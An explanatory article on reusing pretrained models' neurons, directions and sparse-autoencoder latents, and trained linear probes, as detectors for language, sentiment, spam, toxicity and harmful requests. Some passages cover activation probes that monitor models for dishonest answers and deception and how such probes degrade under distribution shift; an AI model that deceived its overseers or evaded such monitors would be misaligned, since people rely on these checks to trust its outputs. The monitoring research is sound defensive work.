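# Reusing features learned by pretrained models as detectors for text, code, images and audio

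## What it means to reuse a model's feature as a detector

A pretrained model is a neural network already trained on a large, general collection of text, images or sound. As it processes an input, it computes many intermediate numbers, some of which track properties people can name, such as the language of a text or the presence of a dog in a photograph. Anyone who can run the model and record these numbers can use one of them as a detector for the property it tracks, without training the model further.

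*Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) reports a French detector in Pythia, a family of open language models from the research group EleutherAI. The researchers ran text in several European languages through the models, recorded the internal numbers, and searched for the single number that best distinguished French from the other languages. They found one that is high on French text and low almost everywhere else, although Pythia was trained only to predict the next piece of text, not to detect French. The model relies on this number to predict French. When the researchers held it at zero in the smallest Pythia model, prediction error on French passages rose by 8% on average, while error on other languages hardly changed.

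To sort documents with this number, one would run each document through the model, average the number over the document, and label the high-scoring documents as French. Andrylie, Rahmanisa and colleagues (2025) tested a fuller version of this method on 15 languages in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages*. They gave each language a set of internal signals, counted how often each set fired in a text, and picked the language with the highest count. With signals from Meta's Llama 3.2 1B, the method worked but scored slightly below fastText, a small conventional text classifier already available for this job.

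### Activations, neurons and directions

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a list of numbers for each token, with 2,048 numbers per list in Llama 3.2 1B. The lists pass through a stack of layers, and each layer computes an update from them and adds it back in. Researchers call these running lists the residual stream.

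Within a layer, the attention part moves information from one token to another, and the multi-layer perceptron (MLP) processes each token separately. The MLP contains thousands of hidden units, called neurons. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the residual stream and passes it through a simple nonlinear function, which gives one number per token. An activation is any intermediate number, or list of numbers, that the model computes. Many image models work the same way on patches of a picture.

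A detector can read a single neuron or a weighted mixture of the numbers in an activation. The weights form a direction, a fixed list with one weight for each number. Projecting the activation onto the direction means multiplying each number by its weight and adding the results. If a token's activation is (2, 5, 1) and the direction is (0.6, 0, 0.8), the score is 1.2 + 0 + 0.8 = 2. Reading the second neuron alone is the special case where the direction is (0, 1, 0), which gives a score of 5. Gurnee and colleagues give a reason to expect single neurons to be more meaningful on their own than single entries of the residual stream. The MLP applies its nonlinear function to each neuron separately, and nothing comparable singles out individual entries of the residual stream.

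A feature is a property of the input that some neuron or direction tracks, although some papers use the word for the direction itself. A user can also skip the search for a feature and use the model's whole output vector as input to another classifier. This vector is called a frozen embedding because the model's own weights stay unchanged.

### The parts of a detector

Turning an activation into a detector requires choosing a location, a score, a pooling method and a threshold. The location is the layer and the neuron or direction within it. The score is the number read there for each token. It can be a neuron's activation, a projection, or a 1 when the signal fires and a 0 when it does not, as in the language counts of Andrylie and colleagues.

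Pooling turns the scores of single tokens into one score for the document, commonly by taking the mean, the maximum or the value at the last token. Gurnee and colleagues point out that averages over a whole passage do not distinguish a neuron for French from a neuron for French nouns, because both averages go up on French text. This hardly matters for sorting documents, but it matters a good deal for finding a French phrase inside an English letter.

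The threshold is the score above which the detector's answer is yes. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) studied a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Each entry in the dictionary is a latent, and they measured how reliably one latent indicates Arabic script at different activation levels. Arabic script makes up only 0.13% of the tokens in the training data, but 81% of the tokens on which this latent is active at all. The share is 25% where the latent is barely active and 98% where its activation exceeds 5. Setting the threshold at 5 therefore gives far fewer false positives than counting any activation, but it misses the Arabic tokens that activate the latent only weakly.

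### Precision, recall, AUROC and distribution shift

Suppose 100 of 1,000 documents are French, and a detector flags 90 documents, 80 of which are French. Its precision, the share of flagged documents that are French, is 80/90, or 0.89. Its recall, the share of French documents that it flags, is 80/100, or 0.80. With a lower threshold, it might flag 190 documents, including 95 of the French ones, which would raise recall to 0.95 but lower precision to 0.50. The F1 score combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which gives 0.84 for the higher threshold and 0.66 for the lower one.

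AUROC needs no threshold. It is the probability that a random positive example scores above a random negative one. Suppose three French documents score 9, 7 and 4, and two non-French documents score 5 and 1. The French document scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5. A value near 0 is as useful as a value near 1, because the signal is reliably lower on the positives and its sign can be flipped. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) reports neurons at both extremes for a language task. One neuron, whose description refers to French connectors or conjunctions, has an AUROC of 1.000, and another, whose description refers to French tokens indicating possession, has an AUROC of 0.017.

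A detector with a high AUROC can still be useless when the property it detects is rare. For example, a detector that catches 90% of Arabic tokens and wrongly fires on 1% of other tokens has a precision of 0.99 on a test set with equal numbers of each. In a million tokens of ordinary text at the 0.13% rate above, it would find 1,170 of the 1,300 Arabic tokens and raise about 10,000 false alarms, for a precision of roughly 0.10. Its AUROC would be the same in both settings.

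Distribution shift is a difference between the data used to build a detector and the data it is later run on. For example, people write Hindi both in Devanagari, its native script, and in Latin letters. In *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure*, Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) looked for the neurons and latents that respond selectively to a language, once using text in its native script and once using the same sentences in Latin letters. They measured overlap as the number of units on both lists divided by the number on at least one. For languages with a non-Latin script the result was typically below 0.3, and for Hindi the two lists hardly overlapped. A Hindi detector built from Devanagari text could therefore do very well when tested on Devanagari and still miss much of the Hindi in a chat log written mostly in Latin letters.

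### Locating, naming and reusing

Researchers in this field tend to group together three different achievements. Locating a feature means finding a neuron or direction whose activation rises and falls with a property in some dataset. Naming it means stating what it responds to in general. Reusing it means running it as a detector on new data and getting answers good enough to act on.

Locating a feature can be very simple. In *Unveiling Language-Specific Features in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, Deng, Wan and colleagues (2025) ranked latents by their mean activation on one language minus their mean activation on the other languages. A high rank alone does not justify naming a latent after a language. In six layers of Google's Gemma 2 2B, the second-ranked latent for French was also among the top two for Spanish.

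A neuron can score highly as a detector for one concept and still respond mostly to something else. In the Pythia study, Gurnee and colleagues searched for a neuron that responds to the titles of arXiv papers and found one with an F1 above 0.95. However, paper titles accounted for less than half of everything that activated it, and the rest were section titles. Their test had compared paper titles with a broad sample of other tokens, which included so few section titles that they barely affected the score. The neuron did respond to paper titles, but "paper title" was the wrong name for what it detects. Even their French neuron needs some qualification, since it also fires on French names in text that is not French.

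An accurate name does not guarantee a good detector. The Arabic latent's name is accurate at high activations, but in the examples that Bricken and colleagues inspected, the latent did not fire on the prefix "al-", the Arabic definite article. A different Arabic latent fired in exactly those places. This doesn't matter for checking whether a page contains Arabic, but someone extracting the Arabic word by word would miss parts of the text and need several latents to recover them.

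Reuse can also succeed with no name at all, as the best-known early case made plain.

### The sentiment neuron

OpenAI researchers Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017), in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, trained a recurrent network to predict the next byte in 82 million Amazon product reviews. The network, an older design than the transformer, had 4,096 units. The researchers froze it and used its final state after reading a review as an embedding. A sentiment classifier trained on these embeddings relied heavily on one unit, whose values on IMDB film reviews formed two separate clusters, one for positive reviews and one for negative. A threshold on this unit alone classified 92.30% of the reviews correctly, compared with 92.88% for a classifier using all 4,096 units. Fixing the unit's value high or low also made the network generate favourable or unfavourable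 reviews.

Radford and colleagues concluded that almost everything the network retained about sentiment was in one neuron. Two years later Donnelly and Roegiest, in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, tested this by removing that neuron. On the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a set of short film reviews, accuracy was 91.76% with every unit and 91.87% without the sentiment neuron. The neuron by itself reached 88.52%. They also trained 1,000 classifiers, each on 100 units drawn at random, and most of them beat the sentiment neuron. Those classifiers had the advantage of using 100 units instead of one, but their results show that plenty of information about sentiment lay elsewhere in the network. The neuron did track sentiment, but it wasn't necessary for classifying it, and a user who cared only about accuracy had no reason to prefer it.

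Donnelly and Roegiest also showed that pooling can greatly affect accuracy. They added the word "Wonderful" to the end of each test review. The classifier that read all the units at the final state dropped from 91.76% to 52.17% accuracy, close to chance, because the last word dominated that state. A classifier that averaged the states over the whole review scored 89.13%. On unaltered short reviews, however, averaging was less accurate, at 88.03%.

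Radford and colleagues ran into distribution shift themselves. On Yelp reviews of local businesses, their full embedding scored 95.22%, slightly below the 95.64% of a linear classifier using short word sequences. They suggested that their network, trained on product reviews, had learned little about hospitality or atmosphere.

### Polysemantic neurons and the superposition hypothesis

Many neurons are harder to interpret than the sentiment neuron. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) described a neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars, and cat legs. They generated images that excite the neuron, and these contained whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts as separate things, which ruled out a subtle visual trait shared by cats and cars. A neuron that responds to unrelated things like this is called polysemantic. Bricken and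 colleagues found one in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text, so a Korean detector built on it would also flag the other three.

The leading explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a model stores more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction and letting the directions overlap a little (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022, *Toy Models of Superposition*). If two directions are 85 degrees apart, each feature adds about 9% of its signal (the cosine of the angle) to the other's score. This overlap does little harm as long as few features are present at once, and a space with thousands of dimensions has room for a huge number of directions that are nearly at right angles.

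Gurnee and colleagues picked out three neurons in one layer of Pythia that each respond to the phrase "social security" and to many unrelated phrases. The unrelated phrases differ from neuron to neuron, so adding up the three activations separated "social security" almost perfectly from every other word combination they observed.

Superposition is only one possible explanation for the polysemantic neurons that researchers observe. The Alignment Forum post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* describes three ways neurons can be polysemantic without superposition. Bricken and colleagues give a small example of their own, in which a model has a single on/off neuron and must predict the next token in four equally common situations, each with a different correct token. If the neuron fires in only one situation, the model predicts that token perfectly but has to guess among three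 tokens the rest of the time, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If the neuron fires in two situations, the model always guesses between two tokens, for a loss of ln 2, about 0.69. Training favours the lower loss, so it favours the neuron with two meanings, even though there is no superposition.

If superposition causes most of the mixing, clean detectors exist as directions that span many neurons, and the task is to find them. If much of the mixing has other causes, finding better directions will not remove all of it.

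### Three views on how to get a detector

Researchers have drawn different conclusions from this history. Some would train a probe, a small classifier that learns from labelled examples which mixture of activations signals the property. A probe can be trained without knowing what the neurons mean, but every new property needs its own set of labels. Others would train an SAE once, have a language model write a short description of each latent, and then choose detectors by their descriptions. A third group would return to using the model's own neurons as detectors. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) argue in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* that neurons are much easier to describe than the polysemantic examples suggest.

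Experiments can settle this disagreement. Picking detectors by name makes sense only if the names are accurate beyond the examples they were based on, and the paper-title neuron suggests they may not be. The detectors must also be about as good as a probe the same user could have trained with some labels. Most of the evidence so far concerns text, and it is unclear how much of it carries over to code, images and sound. A reused feature must also be worth running instead of the small specialised tools that people already use. For example, fastText recognises French slightly better than a large model does, and with less compute.

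## The case for training a probe

The most direct way to build a detector is to train it on labeled examples. To detect harassment in messages, for instance, someone collects passages with and without it, records a model's activations on them, and fits a probe that separates the two groups. Polysemantic neurons are less of an obstacle for a probe, because training searches for a combination of neurons in which the unrelated meanings cancel out.

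Probes also need little data and compute. According to Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, a probe needs a few hundred labelled examples and one matrix multiplication per input. Tillman and Mossing (2025), in *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring*, point out that if a model is already producing the text, getting its activations takes no extra compute.

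### From labelled examples to a threshold

Tsatsos used typical steps to build a detector of harmful requests for four open models. The training data was XSTest, a set of 450 prompts in which alarming words appear in both safe and unsafe requests. For example, "How can I kill a Python process?" is labeled safe and "How can I kill a person?" unsafe. For each prompt, Tsatsos recorded the residual stream after one layer and averaged it over the last eight tokens, which gives 4,096 numbers for Llama 3.1 8B. These numbers were on different scales, so Tsatsos rescaled them to the same mean and spread before fitting the classifier.

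A probe has to be tested on examples that were not used to fit it. With 4,096 numbers per prompt and about 400 training prompts, some direction will almost always separate the training prompts perfectly, even if the labels are random, so training accuracy doesn't show whether the probe works. Tsatsos also held out whole groups of prompts that share the same alarming words, so that the probe could not succeed by detecting words from the training prompts.

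The choice of layer should also rely on training data alone, because picking the layer with the best test score makes a probe look better than it is. There is no agreed best depth. Tillman and Mossing got their best results about 75% of the way through GPT-4o. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, chose a depth of 44% in advance for three open models and came within 0.004 AUROC of the best of ten depths. The choice seems to matter more on unfamiliar data. Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026), in *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*, found that most layers perform about equally well on data like the training set, but performance drops much more at early and final layers when the data changes.

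The last step is to set the threshold, which is usually the score at which the probe's estimated probability is one half. This default makes sense only if positives are about as common in use as in training. For a rare property, a user would raise the threshold until the number of false alarms on held-out examples is tolerable.

### Logistic regression and the difference of means

Most probes are logistic regressions. If x is the pooled activation, w the direction and b an offset, the estimated probability of a positive is

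p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + b))

Training adjusts w and b to minimise

−Σ [y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)] + λ‖w‖²

where y is 1 for positive examples and 0 for negative ones. The sum penalises confident wrong answers. The last term keeps the weights small, which limits overfitting when there are more numbers than examples.

The difference-of-means direction needs no iterative training. It is the average activation of the positives minus the average activation of the negatives:

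w = μ₁ − μ₀

Suppose the positives are (4, 1) and (6, 3) and the negatives are (1, 0) and (3, 2). The averages are (5, 2) and (2, 1), and their difference is w = (3, 1). The positives score 3×4 + 1×1 = 13 and 3×6 + 1×3 = 21, and the negatives score 3 and 11. The point halfway between the two averages, (3.5, 1.5), scores 12. A threshold of 12 classifies all four points correctly, but the closest positive and the closest negative are each only 1 away from it.

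The margin is thin because both classes are spread out along the diagonal, and w picks up some of that spread. Sadeghi and Becker describe a correction that divides it out:

w ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹ (μ₁ − μ₀)

Here Σ is the within-class covariance, I is the identity matrix, and a smaller λ means a stronger correction. In the example, the direction approaches (1, −1) as λ shrinks. Both positives then score 3 and both negatives score 1. Logistic regression with a very weak penalty gives the same direction on these four points.

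On real data, the simpler difference of means often does as well as logistic regression. Agarwal (2026) compared the two in *PoolBench* on 17 concepts, such as sentiment and academic tone, in three open models. The average AUROC was 0.737 for the difference of means and 0.731 for logistic regression. The choice matters more for changing a model's behaviour by adding a direction to its activations. Sadeghi and Becker studied this for truthfulness and sentiment. They found that the best direction for changing behaviour was closer to the difference of means than the best direction for detection was, in 59 of 60 combinations of model, layer and concept.

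### Pooling the tokens

The table shows four ways to pool a passage of S tokens, where a₁ to a_S are the tokens' activations. In the example, five tokens have individual scores w·a of 0, 1, 8, 1 and 0.

| Pooling | Passage score | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Last token | w·a_S | 0 |
| Mean | average of w·a over all tokens | 2 |
| Max | highest w·a of any token | 8 |
| Attention | average of w·a with learned weights | 5, if the weights are 0.1, 0.1, 0.6, 0.1, 0.1 |

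Attention pooling learns a separate direction q, computes q·a for each token, and converts the results into weights that sum to 1. Last-token pooling can work better than this example suggests, because in a transformer the last token's activation can already contain information that attention has gathered from the whole passage.

Agarwal tested 19 pooling rules on passages that were mostly 300 to 500 tokens long. Mean pooling averaged 0.770, the last token 0.764 and max pooling 0.748, while the best rule, which combines windows of tokens, reached 0.780. The averages are close because some concepts were easy to detect under nearly every rule and others failed under all of them. On the concepts in between, the best rule beat the last token by 0.04 to 0.11.

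The ranking varies across other experiments. Tillman and Mossing found the last token clearly better than a mean over normalised activations in GPT-4o. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) reports that the last token was best for detecting environmental content in sentences, but max pooling was best for social and governance content. Max pooling can pick out a signal that only a few tokens carry, but it is sensitive to outliers. Its performance also depends on what one takes the maximum of. Tillman and Mossing took it separately for each entry of the activation, which made their probes worse, as one might expect if single entries of the residual stream mean little on their own.

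Learned attention has more to learn from the same labels than fixed pooling does. In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026), it did consistently worse than mean pooling at first, and balancing the classes closed only part of the gap. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) found that attention probes raised too many false alarms on long inputs, and addressed this by using the highest-scoring token instead of a weighted average.

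### How few positive examples are enough

The main drawback of this approach is that it needs labeled examples, and positives are scarce when the property is rare. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, trained probes with between 1 and 10 positives. They compared training with an equal number of negatives to training with all the negatives they had. The two tasks were detecting spam in the Enron emails with Gemma 2 9B, with 1,750 negatives in the full set, and detecting dishonest answers by Llama 3.3 70B, with 340.

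For the five best types of probe, the extra negatives raised AUROC by an average of 0.045 on spam and 0.055 on dishonesty. Recall at a 1% false-positive rate rose by 0.093 on spam and 0.034 on dishonesty. With 50 to 150 positives, the gain in AUROC almost disappeared. On text-message spam, which was not in the probes' training data, the extra negatives raised AUROC by 0.012 but lowered recall by 0.031, so the benefit may be limited to data like the training set.

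Tyagi and Heimersheim also had GPT-4o mini write more spam based on the real examples. Doubling the positives this way raised AUROC by 0.026 and recall by 0.104, about as much as doubling the real ones. Performance fell when they made 10 or 20 times as many, probably because the probes began to pick up the style of the synthetic emails.

These results are encouraging, but the spam test was easy. Tyagi and Heimersheim kept only emails that the model classified correctly when they asked it directly, with a few examples in the prompt. The experiment shows that a probe can recover an easy judgement from a few labels with little compute, but it doesn't show how well a probe would detect a property that the model has trouble recognising.

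### Asking a question before reading the activations

Prompted probing combines a probe with a direct question. Tillman and Mossing appended a question to each passage, such as whether it contains violence, and told the model to answer yes or no. They then ran a probe on the activation of the last token before the answer. The question is meant to concentrate the relevant information in that activation.

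Researchers compared prompted probes with ordinary last-token probes on GPT-4o, using 2,610 expert-labelled moderation passages, about 10,000 film reviews, and 10,000 of the model's own answers to factual questions, half of them wrong. Prompted probes generally needed the fewest labels, and their lead over ordinary probes was largest when labels were scarcest. With enough labels, probes of either kind could beat the model's own yes-or-no answer, especially at spotting wrong factual answers. Prompted probes also held up at least as well as ordinary ones when trained only on English or only on chat conversations and tested on the rest.

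Asking the model a question about each passage requires an additional run over that passage. Putting the question at the end keeps the extra computation manageable, because one run over the passage can serve many questions. Tillman and Mossing note that they did little to optimise their yes-or-no prompts, so the baseline could probably be stronger. They also report that on the moderation tasks, a much smaller model fine-tuned for the purpose on more data matched or slightly outperformed their best methods.

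The benefit may not carry over to every model. *Do Prompts Reshape Representations?* (2025) found that relevant prompts did not consistently outperform random ones across several models and datasets. Prompts for unrelated tasks sometimes helped, and relevant ones sometimes hurt.

### What a successful probe shows

Suppose a probe identifies parts of speech from a model's activations with 97% accuracy. The model may have worked out each word's part of speech, or the activations may only reveal which word it is, and the probe has memorised the word's usual label. To distinguish these cases, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, gave every word in the vocabulary a fixed random label and trained the same kind of probe to predict it. A probe can succeed at this control task only by memorising. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the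 accuracy on the control task.

On ELMo, an older language model, a linear probe scored 97.2% on real parts of speech and 71.2% on random labels, for a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with a hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5. Its 0.1-point advantage on the real task could therefore come from its greater ability to memorise. Even the linear probe's accuracy is less impressive than it looks, because a linear probe reached 96.3% on an untrained network that processed ELMo's basic word vectors.

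*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticises control tasks as unlike real language, because they give a word such as "love" the same label everywhere, although it is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on the control task fell substantially when a random model replaced the trained one. Selectivity therefore depends on the activations as well as on the probe, so it does not measure only how much the probe memorises.

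Researchers can tailor the control to a shortcut they suspect. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict success or failure from a model's internal state. Position alone could partly predict the outcome, so the control shuffled the labels only among states at the same position. All 50 probes beat this control, by an average of 0.28 AUROC in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 in Qwen 2.5 7B.

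In *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) also question whether a probe's success shows that the model learned the property being probed. In theory, a linear probe can read almost any smooth property of the input from a network with random weights, provided the network has enough outputs. In their simulation with two hidden quantities, about 100 random outputs were enough for near-perfect readings.

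The researchers then tested DINOv3, a pretrained image model from Meta, on generated cartoon scenes in which they knew the position of every person and animal. Linear probes explained 88% of the variance in these positions. Probes on the same architecture with random weights explained 33%, or 66% after the researchers tuned the probe's penalty. Pretraining clearly helped, but probes could recover much of the position information without it.

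Kutluozen and colleagues also ran the test in reverse, predicting the activations from the positions, which separated the two networks more sharply. The positions accounted for 18% of the variation in the pretrained model's activations and 2% in the random model's. The researchers conclude that a successful probe does not show that a property is one of the main axes along which a model organises its inputs.

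### When prediction is enough, and when it is not

Someone who only wants a detector can reply that none of this matters, because a spam filter may rely on memorised words or on a minor direction in the activations as long as it catches spam. On this view, both of Hewitt and Liang's probes are equally good taggers, and a probe should instead be compared with a tool that takes less compute. Tsatsos did this on XSTest, where the probes had AUROCs of 0.88 to 0.93 and the best classifier that used only the text of the prompts had 0.73.

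The reply works as long as new inputs resemble the labelled ones. Tsatsos also ran the probes on OR-Bench, another set of harmful prompts and harmless prompts that sound harmful. The probes scored between 0.67 and 0.84, compared with 0.64 for the text classifier. At the default threshold they flagged 29% to 42% of the harmless prompts. A threshold that caught 90% of the unsafe prompts in XSTest caught only 19% to 34% of the toxic prompts in OR-Bench. The probes had partly learned to detect whether a request sounds harmful, and the extent of this could not be seen from the XSTest scores.

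Labelled data often contains shortcuts. Agarwal's benchmark contrasts research abstracts with Reddit posts to test for academic tone, and legislative bills with Yelp reviews to test for bureaucratic language. Probes scored above 0.90 on both, but they might only be recognising the source. For seven other concepts, such as hedging and causation, the counterexamples were the same passages with the telltale words rewritten. On five of these, the probes did no better than guessing. Shortcuts may not explain the whole gap, since hedging is also subtler than the difference between a bill and a restaurant review.

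Stacey and colleagues measured the effect of distribution shift on more than 2,000 probes that predict whether a model's answer is reliable. Their score is 1 for a perfect ranking of the answers and 0 for a random one. On short answers from Llama 3.1 8B, one of the most robust probes scored 0.63 on data like its training data. It scored 0.46 when they trained it on a mix of other datasets, and 0.32 when they used a single dataset from a different task. The probability that the model assigned to its own answer, which needs no training, scored 0.57 in all three cases.

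Linear probes still did well when Stacey and colleagues trained and tested them on the same dataset. This suggests that the drop did not come mainly from the new data carrying less information about the property, a possibility that *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) warns about. Instead, the relation between that information and the activations had changed. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (2026) found something similar for deception. A probe restricted to 8 to 15 well-chosen components of the activations did almost as well on new data as a probe trained on that data, but choosing the components required labels from the new data.

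Some probes still work after the data shifts. In *Legible Failures* (2026), a fixed probe predicted a model's errors better than the model's own confidence did, in all six models and under each of three changes to the vocabulary or the surrounding text. Changing the model can also hurt a probe's performance less than changing the data. When Tsatsos applied the probes, without retraining, to later models built from the same base, AUROC on XSTest changed by −0.011 to +0.027.

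The original test score doesn't show which of these cases applies. Finding out requires labelled examples from the new setting, and for a rare property there may be none. Without them, the only way to judge whether the probe will keep working is from evidence about what it responds to.

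## The case for a dictionary of named features

The weights of a trained probe don't reveal on their own what the probe responds to. Supporters of SAEs propose first training a dictionary without labels, then describing each latent from the texts that activate it, so that users only have to look up a detector. For example, the announcement of Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), a set of public dictionaries, shows a latent that seems to represent online scams and fraudulent emails. Someone building an email filter could start from this latent before collecting any labelled scams.

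A dictionary may also contain properties that nobody thought to label. In their small language model, Bricken and colleagues found three latents for base64, an encoding that turns data into strings of letters and digits. One fired mostly on letters and another mostly on digits. The third had no obvious pattern, but when the researchers decoded the strings, they found that it fires on base64 that encodes ordinary text. Probably nobody would have thought to collect labelled examples of this in advance.

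### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE consists of an encoder, which computes one value for each latent, and a decoder, which uses these values to rebuild the original activation. If x is the activation, z₁ to zₙ are the latents' values and d₁ to dₙ are their directions, then

z = ReLU(W(x − b) + c)

x̂ = b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₙdₙ

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and x̂ is the rebuilt activation. Training sets the weights W, the offsets b and c, and the directions. A dictionary usually has many more latents than the activation has numbers. *Qwen-Scope* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen team, describes dictionaries with about 64,000 latents for Qwen3 8B, whose activations have 4,096 numbers.

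With that many directions, there are countless ways to rebuild an activation, so the training loss has to favour some over others. Bricken and colleagues minimised

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + zₙ)

The first term of the loss is the reconstruction error, and the second is a sparsity penalty that pushes most of the latents' values to zero. The reasoning is that a model represents a huge number of properties but any one passage has only a few of them, so a decomposition into a few directions is more likely to separate the properties. The loss doesn't reward latents for being meaningful to people, so researchers have to check that afterwards.

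Because this penalty applies to the size of the values as well as the number of active latents, it also shrinks values that should be large. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) replaced it with a rule called TopK. The encoder keeps the K largest values and sets the rest to zero, and the main loss is just the reconstruction error. This gave better reconstructions than the ReLU design with the same number of active latents. However, TopK uses the same number of latents for every token, even when there is little to describe. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) instead sets one limit for a whole batch of tokens, so the number can vary between tokens. This further reduced the error on GPT-2 and Gemma 2 2B.

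Another variant, JumpReLU, gives each latent its own threshold θ. If s is the latent's score before the threshold, then

JumpReLU(s) = s if s > θ, and 0 otherwise

*Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum et al., 2024) explains why JumpReLU's threshold helps. A latent's score is often slightly above zero when its property is absent, and ReLU lets these false positives through. Lowering the offset c would remove them, but it would also reduce the true positives' scores. A threshold removes the weak scores and leaves the strong ones unchanged. The loss adds a fixed penalty λ for each active latent, whatever its value. On Gemma 2 9B, JumpReLU reconstructed activations at least as well as TopK. Training chooses the threshold to balance reconstruction against sparsity, so using it as a detector's cut-off may not give the precision or recall that a user wants.

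Gao and colleagues trained a very large SAE, with 16 million latents, on GPT-4's activations. Without countermeasures, up to 90% of the latents in some of their SAEs stopped firing, but they kept this to 7% in the GPT-4 SAE. When they replaced GPT-4's activations with the SAE's reconstructions, the model predicted text about as well as one trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute, so the SAE missed a good deal of what GPT-4 uses.

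### A latent can be silent when its property is present

Suppose a model's activation has only two numbers, and a French contract produces (0.9, 0.8). The dictionary has a latent for French with direction (1, 0), one for legal text with direction (0, 1), and one for French legal text with direction (0.6, 0.8). The encoder uses the same directions, there are no offsets, and every latent has a JumpReLU threshold of 1.

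| Latent | Score | Value after the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| French | 1 × 0.9 + 0 × 0.8 = 0.9 | 0 |
| Legal text | 0 × 0.9 + 1 × 0.8 = 0.8 | 0 |
| French legal text | 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 1.18 | 1.18 |

Only the third latent fires. The text is French, but the latent for French is silent.

This is a good solution if we consider only the loss. The third latent alone reconstructs the activation as 1.18 × (0.6, 0.8), or about (0.71, 0.94). The squared error is 0.058, or 4% of the activation's squared length. Using the first two latents instead would remove the error but add a second penalty of λ, so the third latent alone gives a lower loss whenever λ is above 0.058.

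Someone who used the French latent to sort documents would miss this contract. The information is still there, since the score before the threshold is 0.9, and a probe with the direction (1, 0) would find it. A latent firing can be good evidence that its property is present, but the latent not firing is much weaker evidence that the property is absent.

### Selecting a latent for a task

A user can search for a latent by its description, which needs no labels but depends on the description being accurate. Alternatively, the user can run labelled examples through the model and the SAE, then rank the latents by the difference in mean value between positive and negative examples, as Deng and colleagues did for languages.

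The latent with the largest difference is not always the best detector, because some latents have larger values than others. Suppose one latent fires on every text, averaging 6 on toxic texts and 4 on harmless ones. Another fires only on toxic texts, where it averages 1.5. The first has the larger difference, but the second is a much more useful detector.

*Qwen-Scope* avoids this problem by comparing how often latents fire. The Qwen team took toxic and harmless texts in 13 languages, with about 4,000 texts per language for selecting latents and 1,000 for testing. They ranked latents by the share of toxic texts in which each fires on at least one token, minus the same share for harmless texts. They kept the top one to ten latents in a layer and labelled a text toxic if any of them fired. In English, the best layer reached an F1 above 0.90 in both Qwen3 1.7B and Qwen3 8B, with no trained classifier.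 Using more than a few latents hardly helped.

A tenth of the selection data was enough to reach about 99% of the full performance. Latents selected on English also worked well in Russian and French, but less well in Arabic and Chinese, and especially poorly in Amharic. A user can trace every positive answer to a particular latent and token, which is harder with a probe that mixes thousands of numbers.

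Half of the test texts were toxic. If only 1% of messages were toxic, a detector with 90% precision and 90% recall on this test would have a precision of about 8%. Because any firing counts as a detection, long texts are also more likely to trigger a false alarm. Raising the threshold would reduce both problems but lower recall.

Gao and colleagues ran a similar search for single latents on 61 labelled datasets, covering properties such as sentiment and language. For each dataset, they fitted a separate classifier to each latent's value and kept the best one. These classifiers did better than ones that used single entries of the residual stream, and they improved as the SAE trained, even though its training didn't use the labels. They used each latent's value before the TopK step, so a latent could contribute even when TopK would have set it to zero.

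### Public dictionaries in 2026

Few users could train a full set of SAEs. For Gemma Scope 2, Google DeepMind stored about 110 petabytes of data and trained more than a trillion parameters in total. Published dictionaries spare users this work. Neuronpedia, an open-source platform, hosts many of them and lets users search more than 50 million latents and other directions by description. Users can also enter a text and see which latents respond most strongly. The interpretability company Goodfire released two dictionaries for Llama models in January 2025 (Balsam, McGrath and colleagues, 2025, *Announcing Open-Source SAEs for Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B*). Neuronpedia later added automated descriptions for the larger one and for a dictionary for OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b (*Fall Update*).

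| Model | Who trained the dictionaries |
|---|---|
| Gemma 3, all sizes from 270M to 27B | Google DeepMind (every layer) |
| Gemma 2 | Google DeepMind |
| Gemma 4 | David Chanin |
| Qwen3 and Qwen3.5, seven models from 1.7B to 35B | Alibaba's Qwen team (every layer) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Goodfire |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Goodfire, EleutherAI, and the OpenMOSS team at Fudan University |
| Olmo 3 7B and 32B | David Chanin (7B) and Bartosz Cywinski (32B) |
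| gpt-oss-20b | Andy Arditi |
| GPT-2 small | OpenAI, Joseph Bloom and others |

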